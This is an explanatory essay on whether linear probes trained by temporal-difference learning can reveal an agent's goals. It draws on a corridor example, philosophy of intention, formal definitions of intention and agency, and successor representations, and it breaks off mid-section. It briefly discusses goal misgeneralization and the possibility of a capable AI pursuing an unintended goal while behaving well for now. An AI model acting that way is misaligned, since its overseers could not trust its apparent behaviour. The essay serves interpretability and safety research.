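# Can probes trained by temporal-difference learning reveal an agent's goals?

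## Agents, hidden states and the question put to a probe

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts, and its actions affect what it observes next. A chess program is an agent, and so is a language model that books someone's travel. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy usually gives probabilities, such as an 80 per cent chance of turning left and a 20 per cent chance of going straight, but it can also specify a single action for each situation.

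Most modern agents run on neural networks, and the people who build and supervise them want to know the agents' goals. One method is to train a probe, a small model that takes a larger network's internal activity as input and predicts some present or future quantity from it. Temporal-difference learning trains a probe to predict a discounted sum of future events, by moving each prediction towards the next signal plus a discounted copy of the prediction one step later. Such a probe might correctly predict an event several steps ahead from an agent's internal activity. Whether this shows that the agent is pursuing the event on purpose depends on what the probe has found in that activity.

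### A corridor with a door

A small example helps distinguish the terms. A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with an open door in cell 3 and an exit in cell 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell per step. Its policy is to go right with probability 1 in every cell, so it reaches the door on its third step and the exit on its fourth, which ends the episode.

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train agents by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more of it. In the corridor, the agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the exit and 0 on every other step.

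Rewards that lie further off usually count for less. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the very next step counts in full, the same reward one step later counts 0.9, and two steps later 0.81. Adding up all future rewards with these weights, and averaging over whatever chance enters into the agent's actions and their results, gives the value of a state:

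V(s) = E[ Σ γ^k R_(t+k+1) ], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here s is the situation at time t (in the corridor, the cell number), R_(t+k+1) is the reward that arrives k + 1 steps later, and E is the average, assuming the agent keeps following its policy. A state's value therefore depends on the policy. For an agent that always walked left, every cell from 0 to 3 would have a value of 0, because the agent would never reach the exit.

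The signal doesn't have to be a reward. If it is instead a 1 when the agent arrives at the door, the same sum measures how soon the agent will get there.

| Cell | Value (exit reward, discounted) | Arrival at the door, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 (door) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (exit) | 0 | 0 |

In cells 0 to 2, the value is exactly 0.9 times the door number because the exit always comes one step after the door. This pattern breaks only in cell 3, where the door is behind the agent and the exit is still ahead. Someone who found a matching signal inside the network but looked only at the first three cells could not tell whether it tracked the door or the exit.

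### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

An observer who sees an agent walk right along the corridor and leave cannot tell from the walk alone where it was heading, or whether it was heading anywhere. The agent may have been heading for the exit, or for the door and then carried on out of habit. It may also have had no destination, only a fixed tendency to go right.

Safety researchers worry about this ambiguity because training does not remove it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended objective, the reward the designers trained on, from the behavioural objective, the reward the agent appears to optimise once conditions change. Their example closest to the corridor is CoinRun, a platform game. In the training levels the coin always lies at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going for the coin and going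 right require the same moves, and the reward cannot favour either one unless the coin is moved.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define the ambiguity precisely in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal, which is another reward function that mostly rewards the same behaviour in training. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a level gives an agent no signal against pursuing the proxy optimally.

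The definition is asymmetric. Suppose the designers cared about the door and gave a reward of 1 the first time the agent reached it. Every policy that gets from cell 0 to the exit as fast as possible also reaches the door as fast as possible. An agent aimed at the exit would therefore get the full reward, and the corridor is non-distinguishing for that pair of goals. This no longer holds if the goals are swapped, because an agent that walks to the door and stops there achieves the door goal perfectly but never reaches the exit. Whether behaviour can expose a wrong goal therefore depends on which goal the designers had in mind, as well as on the layout.

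*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways a policy can go wrong outside its training conditions. It may act incompetently, or it may competently pursue a goal that nobody intended. The usual remedy for incompetence can make a wrong goal more harmful. If an agent plans with a model of how the world responds to its actions, improving that model reduces blunders, but if the agent judges outcomes by the wrong standard, the same improvement helps it plan towards the wrong thing. According to Langosco and colleagues, an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

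An observer can partly work out an agent's goal by changing its environment, for example by moving the exit or bricking up the door, and seeing where the agent goes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, accept that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything relevant, maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the observer can design those environments freely. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions. An agent may fail to reach its goal because it lacks the skill or has a mistaken picture of its surroundings. A system with the wrong goal may also behave well because good behaviour serves that goal for the time being. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,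 a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, make the more general point that two models can give the same output for every input and still compute it in radically different ways.

Behaviour is still useful evidence, and an experimenter who can rebuild the corridor should do so. But its limits give researchers a reason to look inside the network as well.

### What a linear probe does

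A neural network works in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list at a given layer and moment is a hidden state. It is easy to confuse with the state s in the value formula, but s is the cell number in the corridor, while the hidden state is inside the network that steers the agent. In GPT-OSS-20B, the OpenAI language model that Arghal and colleagues used as their agent, each hidden state is a list of 2,880 unlabelled numbers.

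A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The hidden state h comes from the network, and the experimenter trains only the weights w and the constant b. When the target is a category rather than a quantity, a further step turns the sums into probabilities.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes ordinary probe training, which needs a set of hidden states and the right answer for each. For example, a researcher might test whether the first hidden layer of a translation model carries information about the input language. The researcher feeds in English and French sentences, records the activations at that layer, uses the probe to predict the language from them, and adjusts the probe's weights based on the error. The researcher repeats this with new activations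 until the error stops falling. A low final error means that some properties of the activations correlate with the input language.

The network stays frozen throughout, so the probe's errors never change its weights. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which gave the method its name, compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Like a thermometer, a probe takes a reading without changing the network. But a thermometer comes already calibrated, whereas the experimenter has to fit a probe to data, so what the probe measures depends on the examples used for fitting.

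Restricting the probe to a weighted sum leaves it little room to compute the property itself. A more powerful probe would often predict better, but Barez and colleagues point out that its success could mean either that the network holds the property in a complicated form or that the probe is computing it from other features.

A linear probe therefore measures how easily information can be read from a layer more than how much information the layer holds. Alain and Bengio base this on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that further layers can never add information about an input. They compare a viewable picture of a lion with a dump of the file's raw code. The code holds more information, but a person can recognise the lion only in the picture. If the corridor agent sees through a camera, the pixels already contain its cell number implicitly. A linear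 probe can reveal that the network has transformed those pixels so that a weighted sum gives the cell number.

### Information the network may never use

A small hidden state is enough to test whether a successful probe reveals the agent's goal. Suppose the corridor agent's hidden state consists of five numbers, one for each cell, with a 1 for the cell where the agent is standing and a 0 for the others. A linear probe with weights 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0 and 0 and a constant of 0 reproduces the door column of the table without error. But the hidden state records only where the agent is. The information about how far each cell is from the door, for an agent that keeps walking right, is in the probe's weights.

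The network need not use the position. This agent goes right in every cell, so the part of the network that selects actions could ignore all five numbers and always output "right". In that case, setting the five numbers to zero would not change what the agent does, and the probe would read the position perfectly even though the position plays no part in the agent's actions.

Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the problem to how experimenters build probes. They first train the network on its own task, then use it only to supply hidden states for the probe. The experiment therefore gives no evidence of whether the network relies on the information when it does its original task. Barez and colleagues mention that hidden states may contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. Researchers now generally agree that probes measure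 whether information is available, not whether the network causally uses it, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this as well established.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the agent leaves the information unused. Another agent with the same five numbers might use its position at every step to decide which way to turn, and the probe would score just as well on that agent. Telling the two agents apart requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the hidden state and observing what the agent does.

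### Three readings of one prediction

In the corridor example, a probe has learned to predict the door from the agent's hidden state. Its output rises from 0.81 to 1 as the agent approaches the door and drops to 0 once the agent stands in the doorway. Is the door the agent's goal, something it passes on the way to another goal, or something it only predicts?

One reading is that the probe has found a goal, meaning that the agent chooses its actions in order to reach the door and would change them if the door were somewhere else. This reading would matter most to a safety researcher. It also makes the strongest claim, because it covers what the agent would do in corridors it has never been in.

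The probe may instead have found a forecast. The network may represent that a door is coming without having the door as a goal, just as a train passenger can know that a tunnel follows the next station without wanting to go through it. A network might well develop such forecasts if its training rewarded it for predicting its next observation, regardless of how it then used the predictions.

The remaining possibility is that the probe detects a value-correlated feature, something in the hidden state that rises and falls with value but need not be the agent's evaluation of anything. This feature could be the agent's position in the corridor or the number of steps since the start, which are equal for an agent that always begins in cell 0 and always moves right. If the agent is aiming at the exit, the feature might be the exit's value, which over the first three cells differs from the door prediction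 only by a factor of 0.9. The door would then be something the agent passes on the way, and it would be a mistake to label the signal as the door's value.

These readings can all be true at once. An agent that is trying to reach the door will probably also expect to reach it, and will need to track its position to get there. A low prediction error therefore cannot distinguish them, because the probe could achieve one on an agent that is trying to reach the door, an agent that only expects to reach it, or an agent that only counts its steps.

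## How a goal or an intention differs from a forecast

If something went wrong, an agent trying to reach a door would act differently from one that only expects to reach it. Philosophers have studied this difference mostly in people, under the name of intention. A person's intention is what they mean to bring about, while a forecast is what they think will happen, whether or not they want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists three forms of intention: intending to do something later, doing something intentionally, and acting with a further purpose. The last is closest to what a safety researcher hopes to find with a probe.

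### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe gives the example of a student who says, "I am going to fail this exam." If the student hasn't studied, the sentence is an estimate of the future, and not having studied is the evidence for it. If the student means to hand in a blank paper to annoy a parent, the same sentence expresses an intention. Anscombe distinguishes the two by how the speaker could justify the statement when asked "Why?", since an intention calls for a reason for acting and an estimate calls for evidence.

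In Anscombe's best-known example, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by crossing out "butter". If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

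Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. When a belief or forecast doesn't match the world, it should change, whereas when a desire or intention doesn't match, the world should change. A researcher with a probe is like someone who finds one of the lists on the pavement and can't tell from the words which kind it is. Only a mismatch between the list and the world would reveal that.

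By this standard, a value function is like the detective's list. If less reward arrives than it predicts, the estimate needs correcting. The agent may use the estimate to choose its actions, but the estimate is still a forecast, and even an accurate forecast can fail to show what the agent's goal is. Some representations may both describe the world and direct action. The philosopher Ruth Millikan gives the example of a bee's dance, which indicates where the nectar is and directs other bees to it. So a hidden state that holds a forecast could also help steer the agent.

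Anscombe also describes a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that the water is poisoned. When asked why he is poisoning the people inside, he says he doesn't care about that and is only doing his job. Anscombe doesn't think a person can settle what he intends merely by what he says, but she does give a necessary condition for acting for a purpose. Someone who pumps in order to poison the household can't accept "if you pump, they won't be poisoned" and still pump for that purpose, while the indifferent worker can accept it and keep pumping.

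Anscombe also argues that when we call an action intentional, we are not mentioning an extra feature that the action has at the time. If she is right, a probe's reading of one hidden state at one moment can't alone settle whether an action is intentional, because the answer also depends on what the agent would do if the facts were different. Her claim is about the concept of intention, though, so it doesn't rule out that some agents have an internal state that plays the part of an intention.

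### What an intention does for a planner

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts from the observation that people plan. They decide in advance what they will do, sometimes between options that attract them equally, and their plans guide what they do later. In Bratman's theory, an intention, unlike a forecast, requires people to work out how to achieve it, rules out conflicting plans, and guides their effort. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday evening has to work out how to get to the airport, can't also agree to give a talk that evening, and looks for another road if the usual one is closed.

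Forecasts prompt reasoning too. A person who expects rain may decide to take an umbrella. But they don't look for ways to make it rain, and they don't reject plans that would prevent it.

Bratman's two bombers show why the difference between an intention and a forecast matters. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces the case to Anscombe's writing on terror bombing and to similar cases from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. The strategic bomber attacks a weapons factory to weaken the enemy and foresees that the bombs will kill civilians nearby. The terror bomber drops the same bombs to kill those civilians and so break the enemy's will. Both expect the same number of deaths, so a perfect probe for expected deaths would give the same reading for both.

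Bratman's three tests distinguish the terror bomber, who intends to kill the civilians, from the strategic bomber, who only expects them to die. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill them, for example by choosing an hour when they will be at home. If he is also considering a troop movement that would alarm the enemy into evacuating them, he has to reject it because it would ruin his plan, whereas the strategic bomber can order it. If the civilians move, the terror bomber changes his target to follow them.

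Some philosophers hold that an intention is a kind of belief, one that a person reaches by deciding what is worth doing instead of by weighing evidence. The strategic bomber is a problem for this theory. He also decides to fly knowing that people will die, and through that decision he comes to believe that he will cause their deaths. The theory then seems to count the deaths as intended, though he only foresees them. If so, telling an intention from a forecast requires knowing what effects the belief has afterwards, as well as what it is about and how it arose.

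### Fixing the outcome and asking again

Computer scientists have turned these ideas into definitions that one can calculate with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to different causal models of the world and by a utility function, which scores how good each complete outcome is for the agent. Suppose the agent does a. It intends to affect some outcome O if, with O fixed at whatever a would have made it, an alternative action would be at least as good:

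E[u(a)] ≤ max E[u(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it)]

Here u is utility, E is the average over what the agent thinks possible, and the maximum runs over a chosen set of alternatives a′. O may be a group of outcomes, but it must be the smallest group that meets the condition, which excludes side effects.

In an example with invented numbers, each bomber loses 1 by flying. The strategic bomber gains 10 from the factory's destruction and loses 2 from the deaths. The terror bomber gains 10 from the deaths and nothing from the factory's destruction.

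| Choice | Strategic bomber | Terror bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the raid | 7 | 9 |
| Stay home, nothing happens | 0 | 0 |
| Stay home, factory destroyed anyway | 10 | 0 |
| Stay home, civilians die anyway | −2 | 10 |

The strategic bomber would rather stay at home if the factory were going to be destroyed anyway, but would still fly if the civilians were going to die anyway, so he intends the destruction and not the deaths. The terror bomber has the opposite preferences, so he intends the deaths.

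An agent can intend to affect an outcome without intending the result that follows. A doctor who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require an intended result to be the best of those the agent thinks its action might produce.

Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome depends on which variables the model of the situation contains. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it can reach five others. If the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, the agent intended only the collision, but if a single variable covers both, the agent intended the death. A probe's designer makes a similar choice when deciding whether to look for a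 door, an exit or both.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revises this definition to correct a fault. In its example, a system that recommends videos is rewarded whenever the user keeps watching, and a user who falls asleep with the app running counts as watching. The earlier definition implies that the system intends the user to fall asleep, because that is the best possible outcome, even though the system can't influence it. Under the new definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision brings that outcome about in its own model of the world. This includes necessary steps towards a goal, so a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans.

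Ward and colleagues also propose a test that needs no access to the agent's utilities. An observer fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The test matches their definition exactly if the agent acts optimally under every such change and switches policy only for a strict gain. They apply it to CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level. An agent trained on ordinary levels still ran to the end when experimenters put the coin in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin.

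The test can also mislead. Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to translate a French text on making an explosive into English, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. It probably refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous, but under a naive reading of the test, the refusal would show that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. A change in behaviour is evidence of an aim only if the experimenter changed nothing else that matters to the agent.

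### Systems that would have acted otherwise

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. This is narrower than the usual sense of a system that observes and acts. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is very good at stopping the water, but it isn't an agent by this definition, because it would sit the same way in a wider pipe.

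The main example is a mouse on ice between two squares. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped three times out of four, choosing left would give it the same 70 per cent, and a mouse that had learned about the change would switch to left.

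If someone converted a thermostat's heater into a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, so by this definition it is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the policy itself is frozen once training stops. A probe reads this frozen network, and the goal may have guided only the training that shaped it. A frozen network can still adapt if its input contains information about a change, as a language model's prompt can.

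### Values in the way a mind divides the world

All these definitions assume that an agent's values are represented as a utility or a reward. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of people's values are instead in how they divide up the possibilities. In the paper's example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist who rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy. She still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she may choose a different meal than if she had asked "spicy or not?"

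In reinforcement learning, an agent's state space is the set of situations and options it tells apart. Aronowitz contrasts Masha with a robot built to escape from hedge mazes. The robot's designers can work out which simplified map earns the most reward for the computing it needs, so how the robot divides up situations merely reflects its reward. People's divisions have other sources. In one experiment, French speakers watching a film were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Aronowitz concludes that valuing consists partly of such divisions, because they have causes of their own and carry information about values that current reward doesn't supply.

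One could answer that Masha has new values and an outdated habit of thought. Either way, the habit affects what she eats, and a reading of her expected reward leaves it out. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) make a related computational proposal in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. For example, someone who only wants to get to the park can treat every route as the same, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass the café from those that don't.

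If they are right, a probe trained to predict a single number could miss part of a goal even when it predicts that number perfectly. A researcher would also have to find out which situations the hidden states represent differently. Aronowitz limits her argument to people and other agents whose distinctions between situations have sources besides reward. A language model may well be such an agent, since it learns many of its distinctions from human text before any training on reward.

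### The view that no inner goal is needed

The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead proposed that an observer treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this predicts the system's behaviour well, the observer is justified in speaking of its goals. On this view, nothing inside the system has to represent the goal, so a probe that found no goal signal would not show that the agent had no goal.

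MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. They take a utility function and ask how well the hypothesis that the system is pursuing it predicts the system's choices, compared with random guessing. To avoid assuming perfect skill, they consider every level of success the system could have and, for each, the most random policy that reaches it. The score is the best prediction any of these policies gives:

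score = max E[ log p(action) − log(1/n) ]

Here p(action) is the probability the model policy gives to the action the system took, and n is the number of actions available. A mouse that moves towards its cheese 80 per cent of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect, however well it predicts that outcome.

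The score depends on the circumstances in which it is measured. The corridor agent that goes right out of habit would get the maximum score for pursuing the exit, as long as the exit stayed on the right. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, and that understanding the network's internal workings might also help.

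In some mazes, Arghal and colleagues left a key that opened nothing, and their language-model agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75 per cent went towards the key. An observer could predict the agent better by attributing to it a small desire for keys, and on Dennett's interpretive view that is a reason to say it has one. Someone who thinks goals are inner causes would want to know what in the network produced those moves. Moving the key to see how the agent's moves change would be informative on either view.

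### Two marks of an aim

These accounts disagree about what a goal is, but they suggest two marks that an experimenter can look for.

An agent with an aim changes its actions when their effect on the outcome changes. Suppose someone rewires the corridor so that the command "right" moves the agent left, and the agent can see where it ends up. If it is aiming at the exit, it should start using "left". If it only has a habit of giving the command "right", it will keep doing so and never leave cell 0. To show an aim, the new actions must again lead towards the outcome, because an agent trying to avoid the outcome would also change its actions.

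The aim also persists when the agent expects to fail. Ward and colleagues describe a robotic surgeon whose patient has little chance of surviving an operation and none without it. The surgeon expects the patient to die but still aims to save them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would say "hopes" here instead of "intends", but the choice of word doesn't affect the test. In the corridor, suppose the exit now opens only one time in ten and the episode ends either way. The value of cell 0 falls from 0.729 to 0.0729, and a forecast of escape also falls tenfold. An agent that wants to get out should still walk right if it has no better option. A probe that tracks either quantity would show a large drop even though the aim had not changed.

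Foreseen side effects lack both marks. If the strategic bomber learns that his bombs will no longer harm anyone outside the factory, he doesn't look for another way to kill the civilians. If the civilians survive the bombing, he has no reason to send a second plane.

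## What the probe is asked to predict

A probe trained by temporal-difference learning predicts whatever signal its designer chooses, such as reward, arrivals at a door or the reading of a light sensor. To define the prediction, the designer must also choose how far ahead to predict and what the agent will be doing during that time.

### Three choices that define a question

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) treats an ordinary value function as the exact answer to the question of how much reward will follow from a given state if the agent keeps to its policy. A learner's estimate is accurate to the extent that it matches this answer. The same reasoning applies to any signal, not just reward, and *Horde* calls the resulting function a general value function.

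Defining one takes a cumulant, a discount factor and a policy. The cumulant is the signal to add up. The discount factor may vary from state to state, which lets a prediction stop when some event occurs. The policy is the behaviour that the prediction assumes from now on, and it need not be the agent's own. The general value function is then

q(s) = E[ C_(t+1) + γ_(t+1) C_(t+2) + γ_(t+1) γ_(t+2) C_(t+3) + … ]

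where C_(t+1) is the cumulant on arrival in the next state, γ_(t+1) is the discount factor there, and E averages over the futures that start in s and follow the chosen policy. If C is reward and γ is the same everywhere, this is the ordinary value function again. Sutton and colleagues also list a fourth choice, a bonus for the state where the prediction stops. Later work often includes any such bonus in the cumulant and keeps three choices, as Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) do in *General Value Function Networks*.

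Discounting by 0.9 also gives the same average as adding up the undiscounted signal in a world that has a 10 per cent chance of ending after every step. For an agent in cell 0 of the corridor, the chance that the world lasts until it steps into the doorway is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With a discount factor of γ, the world lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, so the prediction covers about ten steps when γ is 0.9 and about a hundred when γ is 0.99.

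The question "How soon will I reach the door if I go on like this?" determines a policy, a cumulant and a discount factor. "Go on like this" means the policy is the agent's own. "The door" means the cumulant is 1 when the agent enters cell 3 and 0 otherwise. "How soon" means the discount factor is below 1, so that an earlier arrival gives a higher number. Other choices of these three give different questions about the same door.

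| Question | Cumulant | Discount factor | Answers from cells 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon will I reach the door? | 1 on entering cell 3 | 0.9 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |
| How many steps will it take? | 1 on every step | 1, and 0 at the door | 3, 2, 1 |
| Will I reach it at all? | 1 on entering cell 3 | 1, and 0 at the door | 1, 1, 1 |

The answer to the first question combines timing and probability. In a corridor where outcomes are partly random, 0.81 could mean certain arrival on the third step, or an 81 per cent chance of arriving on the next step and no chance of arriving later.

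Sutton and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to predict the answer to the second question, "How much time do I have before hitting an obstacle?" The prediction assumed a policy of always driving forward, and the count stopped when the front sensor's reading passed a threshold. The robot learned to predict the time to impact accurately, even though it was actually cycling between driving forward, reversing and resting.

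*When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) distinguishes the parameters that define a predictive question from those that determine how a learner arrives at its answer. In a probing study, the experimenter sets the question by choosing a cumulant, such as one about doors, and a discount factor, and usually by taking the agent's recorded behaviour as the policy. The answer often takes the form of a linear probe. *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (2023) estimates a general value function as a weighted sum of features, which is a linear probe when the features are the agent's hidden state.

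### Eight value functions and a robot spinning at random

In Horde, many small learners called demons run on one robot. A prediction demon estimates a general value function for a given policy, learning what Sutton and colleagues call "declarative facts". A control demon estimates the value function for the policy of always taking the action with the highest estimated value, so it can learn how to achieve a goal. Both kinds can use the same cumulant.

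In one experiment, eight control demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading, such as the speed of a wheel or the strength of a magnetic field. None of them controlled the robot while learning. Instead, it rotated left, rotated right or stopped at random, with a bias towards repeating its last action, for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each. The researchers occasionally paused the learning and let one demon control the robot for 250 steps. By the end, all eight could bring their sensor reading close to its maximum.

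For nearly three hours, the robot carried eight steadily improving estimates of how to maximise eight sensors, but they affected its movement only in test sessions, when the researchers connected one to the wheels. A probe that recovered one of these estimates outside those sessions would have found a real value function for a goal that the robot was not pursuing. Even a perfectly read value function therefore reveals a system's goal only if the function also helps select the system's actions.

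### Counting future visits

A researcher can ask about every state at once instead of about one door. Peter Dayan introduced this idea in 1993 as the successor representation. Gershman, Moore and colleagues write in *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context* that its purpose was to help a learner generalise between states with similar successors. Each entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of times the agent visits state s′ if it starts in s and follows its policy.

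To calculate M, let P be the matrix of one-step probabilities under the policy, so that P(s, s′) is the chance of moving from s to s′. Multiplying P by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and so on. Adding up all the steps with their discounts gives

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)^(−1)

The identity matrix I counts the state the agent is in now. Many authors start counting one step later, among them Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, a survey that covers artificial intelligence, neuroscience and psychology. Their version is P(I − γP)^(−1), which counts arrivals only. For the corridor with γ = 0.9, it gives these numbers:

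| Starting cell | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (door) | Cell 4 (exit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The choice of convention can change what a probe seems to have found. If a researcher counts from the present moment, the door column becomes 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the same as the exit column in the table. This is because an agent that never turns back is in the doorway exactly when its next step is into the exit. Two researchers using different conventions could therefore train probes with identical outputs, and one would call the result a door signal while the other called it an exit signal.

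Once M is known, value follows by multiplication:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all states s′

Here R(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′. With a reward of 1 at the exit, the value of cell 0 is 0.729. If the designers move the reward to the door, that value becomes 0.81, but M stays the same as long as the agent keeps walking right. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) calls M the dynamics and R the goals.

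The label "dynamics" is incomplete because M also depends on the policy, which training may have shaped around a goal. Carvalho and colleagues show this in a small maze. For an agent that moves at random, M is large only for states near the start, and it is 0.16 for one state on the shortest path to the goal. Under the optimal policy, M is 0.66 for the same state and 0 for a state off the path. A trained agent's successor representation therefore carries a trace of its goal. But the trace is the agent's usual route, which anyone could see by watching the agent, and in the corridor that route runs through the door as well as the exit. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes M under a fixed policy as a type of temporal distance between states, which fits the corridor well.

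### Features and the weights on them

A camera-guided robot or a language model can be in far too many states for anyone to list them all in a matrix. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of states with a shorter list of features, written φ, and predict the discounted sum of each. The predictions, written ψ, are called successor features. If reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights w, then value is the same weighted sum of the predictions:

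V(s) = ψ(s) · w

In the corridor, the features could be "arriving at the door" and "arriving at the exit". From cell 0, ψ is (0.81, 0.729). Weights of (1, 0) reward the agent for reaching the door and give a value of 0.81, while weights of (0, 1) reward it for leaving and give 0.729. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal that values water when thirsty and food when hungry. The animal can keep its predictions of where each path leads and change only the weights. Tasks in their framework differ only in the weights w, and they write that this difference is "essentially the agent's goal".

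A probe trained on door arrivals estimates one entry of ψ. If Barreto and colleagues' division holds inside the agent, the probe has found the part that stays the same when the goal changes, and a researcher interested in the goal should look for w instead. But a network trained on a single fixed reward may not store w separately, since it can learn the value directly or just learn the right actions. Barreto and colleagues also mention that a weight can reflect how available a feature is as well as how desirable it is, so even separately stored weights might not be a clean record of the agent's goals.

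Amir and colleagues object to separating how an agent describes the world from how it evaluates it, arguing that both come from its goal. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to represent which cars are taxis and whether they are free. If they are right, the choice of features in φ already gives some information about the goal. But a door that is easy to read from the hidden state is weak evidence that doors matter to the agent, because it could represent a door for many reasons. An agent that only wants to leave the building still has to notice the door, as does one that has learned to avoid it.

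### One readout for two destinations

In cells 0 to 2, every exit prediction is the door prediction multiplied by the discount factor, γ. Changing γ doesn't help, because it only changes the ratio between the two predictions. With γ = 0.5, for example, the door predictions are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the exit predictions are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5.

A linear probe that predicts the door from these three cells therefore also predicts the exit once its weights and constant are multiplied by 0.9. The two probes point in the same direction in the space of hidden states, so a search for "the door direction" will also find "the exit direction". The same goes for any mixture of the two. An agent that gained 2 at the door and lost 1.11 at the exit would have values of about 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in these cells, the same as an agent that gained 1 at the door and nothing at the exit.

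We can use data from cell 3 to distinguish the two predictions, but not to determine which outcome the agent is aiming at, because both predictions are true of any agent that walks right, whatever its reason. More recordings of the same walk would make both probes more precise but wouldn't show us the agent's aim.

### States made of predictions

In the corridor, the hidden state records a position and the probe's weights convert it into a prediction. Some researchers have built systems in which the state itself consists of predictions.

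*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) describes a system by its responses to tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if someone takes those actions. In the paper's example, a system has five states in a row. The action "float" moves it one state left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the move would run off the end. "Reset" moves it to the far right. The system shows a 1 if someone resets it when it is already at the far right, and a 0 otherwise.

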